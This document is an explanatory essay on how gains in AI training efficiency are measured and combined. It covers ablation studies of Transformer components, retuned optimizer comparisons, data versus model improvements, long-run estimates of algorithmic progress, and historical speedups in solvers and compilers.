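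More often the combined gain is smaller than the product, for example because two changes remove the same waste. Suppose a run needs 100 units of compute, 50 of which only make up for unstable updates. A better normalization method removes 40 of those 50, and so does a better optimizer. Each alone makes training 1.67 times as efficient, and the product of the two gains is 2.8. But together they can remove at most 50 units, so the actual gain is at most 2.

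A badly tuned baseline also inflates the product. Suppose an old optimizer needs 100 hours with the customary learning rate (the size of each update) and 50 hours with the best one, while a new, well-tuned optimizer needs 40. Comparing the new optimizer with the customary setup gives a speedup of 2.5, although the new optimizer contributes only 1.25. Multiplying 2.5 by the twofold gain from tuning the old optimizer gives 5, twice the true total.

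A gain can depend on the size of the model. If two independent changes each improve efficiency by a factor of 1.4 in a small model but only 1.1 in a large one, their combined gain is 1.96 in the small model and 1.21 in the large one. Other gains grow with scale. If a change improves efficiency by a factor of 2 in a small run, and that factor grows 1.5 times with every tenfold increase in compute, the gain is about 10 in a run that uses 10,000 times as much compute.

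### Removing innovations from a small model

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how gains combine. They started from a modern Transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss:

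| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer's operations | Normalization after them | 1.87× |
| AdamW, the standard variant of Adam | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | Under 1.05× |

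They then reversed four changes at once (the activation function, normalization, position encoding and schedule). The product of the separate gains is 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Single training curves give 2.7, which may be the fairer comparison because the separate gains also came from single models. The combined gain is smaller than the product either way, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

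A broader comparison included the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer appeared in 2017. In that comparison, the product of the separate gains was 21.7, while the measured gain was 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the separate figures are too high because components depend on each other. Removing one component from a modern model may hurt performance more than lacking that component did in an older model. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit that engine.

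The comparison used a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. A model with that loss is very weak, typically giving the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, and the gains could combine differently in better models.

### One invention and growing budgets

To see how the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They fitted the same kind of curve to each type:

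loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. For the same loss, the LSTM therefore needs a multiple of the Transformer's compute that grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times as large. Within the tested range, the advantage rose from a factor of 7.9 to 29.

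The older-style Transformer, without the four later changes, had an exponent of 0.089. Gundlach and colleagues consider this close enough to 0.093 to treat the benefit of those changes as independent of scale. If the small difference is real, though, the benefit would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOPs.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other gain that grows with scale, a better split of compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training text should grow about equally. With 10²² FLOPs, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule, in the formula Gundlach and colleagues use, gives 5 billion parameters and about 320 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla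 rule, a model can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.4 times less compute. By the same calculation, the gain is only 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 18 times at 10²⁴.

Extrapolated to a large training budget of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the gains since 2012 come to a factor of 3,360:

- 352 from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule
- 3.7 from switching to the Chinchilla rule
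- 2.6 from everything else, including a factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues took from the literature for mixture-of-experts models

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, the first two items make up 88% of the total. Without the effect of scale, the gains are much smaller. Together, the changes they removed explain less than a factor of 10 in small models. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenization brings the total to a factor of 76.

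A gain that depends on scale can look like a series of inventions whose gains compound. Suppose a laboratory trains ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers. The 63% growth comes entirely from using more compute with the same method.

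#### What critics answer

The extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. The two gains that grow with scale still make up most of the total in each case.

Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that scale matters but calls the extrapolation heroic. It also objects that Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on better data and left out post-training, the training a model gets after pretraining. Models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, so growing budgets can't explain all progress. The essay considers better data a more likely explanation for these recent improvements.

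*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay whose author admits having no experience training language models, mostly agrees with Gundlach and colleagues. But it points out that they omitted methods that make long contexts practical, as well as several smaller tricks. The author guesses that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, contributed about a factor of 10, or roughly 30% a year.

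### Retuned optimizers

Optimizers are a good test of published claims because many papers compare a new optimizer with the same baseline, AdamW. Most claimed speedups are between 1.4 and 2 times. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning each one separately.

Wen and colleagues changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. The models had between 130 million and 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. To calculate a speedup, they estimated how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss, and divided this by the amount the other optimizer had used.

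Tuning AdamW sped up training as much as many of the new optimizers were said to. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe from GPT-3 made training up to twice as fast. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW.

The advantage also shrank with model size. Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT speedrun, and a similar method called Soap were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in small models, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon no longer improved the average benchmark score, which was 67.0% with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. A fitted curve predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

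That prediction is weak because it extends the curve to a model almost six times as large as any in the study. The settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models also came from formulas and were checked against a full search only for AdamW, so Muon's settings may have been further from the best ones.

A method that cuts the text needed for training by a factor of 1.1 saves no time if its slower update makes each step take 10% longer. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation keeps the extra time per step below 10%, but even a smaller slowdown would offset part of the gain.

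#### Two follow-ups from 2026

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) again found a speedup of about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a new variant, which holds the overall size of weight matrices constant during training, was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew in longer runs. It also reached a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, though both runs used settings chosen by hand. The shrinking gain was therefore at least partly due to a weakness in the earlier version of Muon that a later improvement could fix.

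*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two language models and two image models, starting each pair from the same initial weights. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons. When they were compared by training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language. In Muon's standard implementation, the optimizer took more than half of the training time.

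That overhead depends on the implementation, since speedrun contributors had reduced it to less than 2%. A method that reduces the text needed for training by the same published amount can therefore speed up training at one laboratory and slow it down at another.

Muon also depended more on good tuning. With one candidate setting chosen at random, the expected shortfall on the study's validation measure was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. A laboratory that can't do much tuning may lose more from a poor setting than it gains from the better optimizer.

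### Better data and better models

Gains from data and from model design might combine better than gains from several changes to the same model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven public text collections, with one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

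Better text increased training efficiency by a factor of 12.0 over the six years, and better models increased it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiplied, the combined factor would be 44. But replacing the oldest recipe and text with the newest increased efficiency by a factor of only 1.57 per year, or 15 over the six years. Patel and Han's error range of 1.49 to 1.65 per year corresponds to a factor of 11 to 20 over the same period, still far below 44.

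Patel and Han nevertheless call the two kinds of gain mostly independent. In their grid of benchmark scores, adding one effect for the model and one for the text explains 88% of the variation. This is compatible with the shortfall, because two effects can explain most of the variation across a grid even if the best model and the best text together do worse than the sum of the effects predicts. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, so chance accounts for some of the remaining 12%.

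The gains from data may run out sooner than those from algorithms. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed stock. They also expect selection to matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. Synthetic text might extend the supply, but they didn't test this.

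### Estimates of long-run progress

Long-run estimates compare whole models from different years, so they don't require multiplying separate figures. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which a later date has the same effect as a larger model or more data. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 per year, usually rounded to 3.

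Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a broad measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is the benchmark's slope, and σ is an S-shaped function that ranges from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the values together puts models on one scale, even if they never took the same test. The researchers could then estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. This scale later became the Epoch Capabilities Index.

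Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a more direct method in 2025. He picked a level of capability, found the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measured the slope. This gives the rate at which later developers catch up with a result that someone has already achieved. Epoch AI lists the estimates as follows:

| Estimate | Method | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
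|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Main statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Alternative regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Slope at a fixed capability | 16× (median), 20× (best guess) | 2× to 200× |

The range in the first row is wider than the original because it uses updated data. Over five years, a factor of 3 per year compounds to 243, while a factor of 16 per year compounds to about a million.

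#### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining and measures how well models predict ordinary text. The later estimates use benchmarks, so they also include some gains from post-training and the benefit of data chosen to resemble the tests.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, also makes catching up appear to require less compute than it does, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This apparent 33-fold gain leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress.

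Small samples can produce absurd estimates of annual efficiency gains. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounding that single gain monthly for a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The statistical models have a different weakness. They assume that all laboratories use equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the models can attribute the effect of one to the other. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the 2024 estimate of the growth rate by up to a factor of nine, though the bias can also make the estimate too low.

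*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that some industry estimates may count gains twice. For example, a company running at 60% utilization buys more chips, drops to 40% because of slower connections, then returns to 60% through better software. Calling the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and multiplying it by the growth in compute would overstate the total, since the company only regained what it had lost. Counting FlashAttention's recovery of utilization on each new chip as a new gain would overstate the total in the same way.

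Epoch AI's own best guess is that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Epoch acknowledges that this looks odd, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design.

### Steady progress and growing effort

The long-run estimates are the best evidence that efficiency gains keep multiplying, since even the lowest central estimate adds up to a large factor within a decade. But the number of researchers and the compute for experiments grew over the same years, and in the growth model, progress can stay steady under those conditions even if returns diminish steeply.

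Larger training runs add to the measured rate too. If scale-dependent gains contribute a factor of 1.63 a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with LSTMs, and the overall rate is 3-fold a year, everything else contributes a factor of about 1.8. Epoch AI notes that existing models of self-accelerating AI research omit this effect and count gains from larger runs as gains from research.

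Estimates for small models of fixed size largely exclude the effect of larger budgets, and they are much lower than a factor of 3 per year. Patel and Han's joint figure is 1.57 per year even with better data, and the FLOPs needed to train GPT-2 fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 per year. These estimates may miss methods that help only at scale, so they could be too low for leading laboratories. The rates still compound to a factor of about 90 to 200 over ten years, but they don't measure how much additional research was needed to sustain them.

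### Solvers and compilers

Two older kinds of software have much longer records. One is the mathematical-programming solver, which finds the best solution to problems with many constraints, such as scheduling an airline's crews. In the hardest common type of problem, mixed-integer programming, some of the answers must be whole numbers.

Robert Bixby, a co-founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, compared successive versions of CPLEX on the same machine. From 1991 to 2007, the speedups on mixed-integer problems multiplied to more than 29,000-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. Multiplying them is reasonable here because each new version already contained the earlier improvements. The largest speedup, roughly tenfold, came in 1998, when the developers implemented many ideas that researchers had published over the previous decades.

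Thorsten Koch and colleagues later compared solvers from around 2001 and 2020 on the same hardware. Mixed-integer solvers had become about 50 times as fast overall, or about 1.2 times as fast each year. This was slower progress than in Bixby's series but still a large total gain after decades of work, although the two studies used different problems and methods.

Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, improved much less. In 1998, Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research observed that switching on a compiler's optimizations made typical programs about four times as fast. He spread this gain over about 36 years of research and concluded that compiler optimization makes programs 4% faster each year, doubling their speed every 18 years. Computer hardware was then improving by about 60% a year. This estimate for compilers, known as Proebsting's law, is rough because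 it compares one compiler with its optimizations on and off, rather than compilers from different decades.

Solvers had more room to improve because a better search method can rule out huge numbers of possible solutions without checking them. Compilers, like faster kernels, mostly have to carry out the computation the programmer wrote, so they can save little more than the time the hardware wastes.
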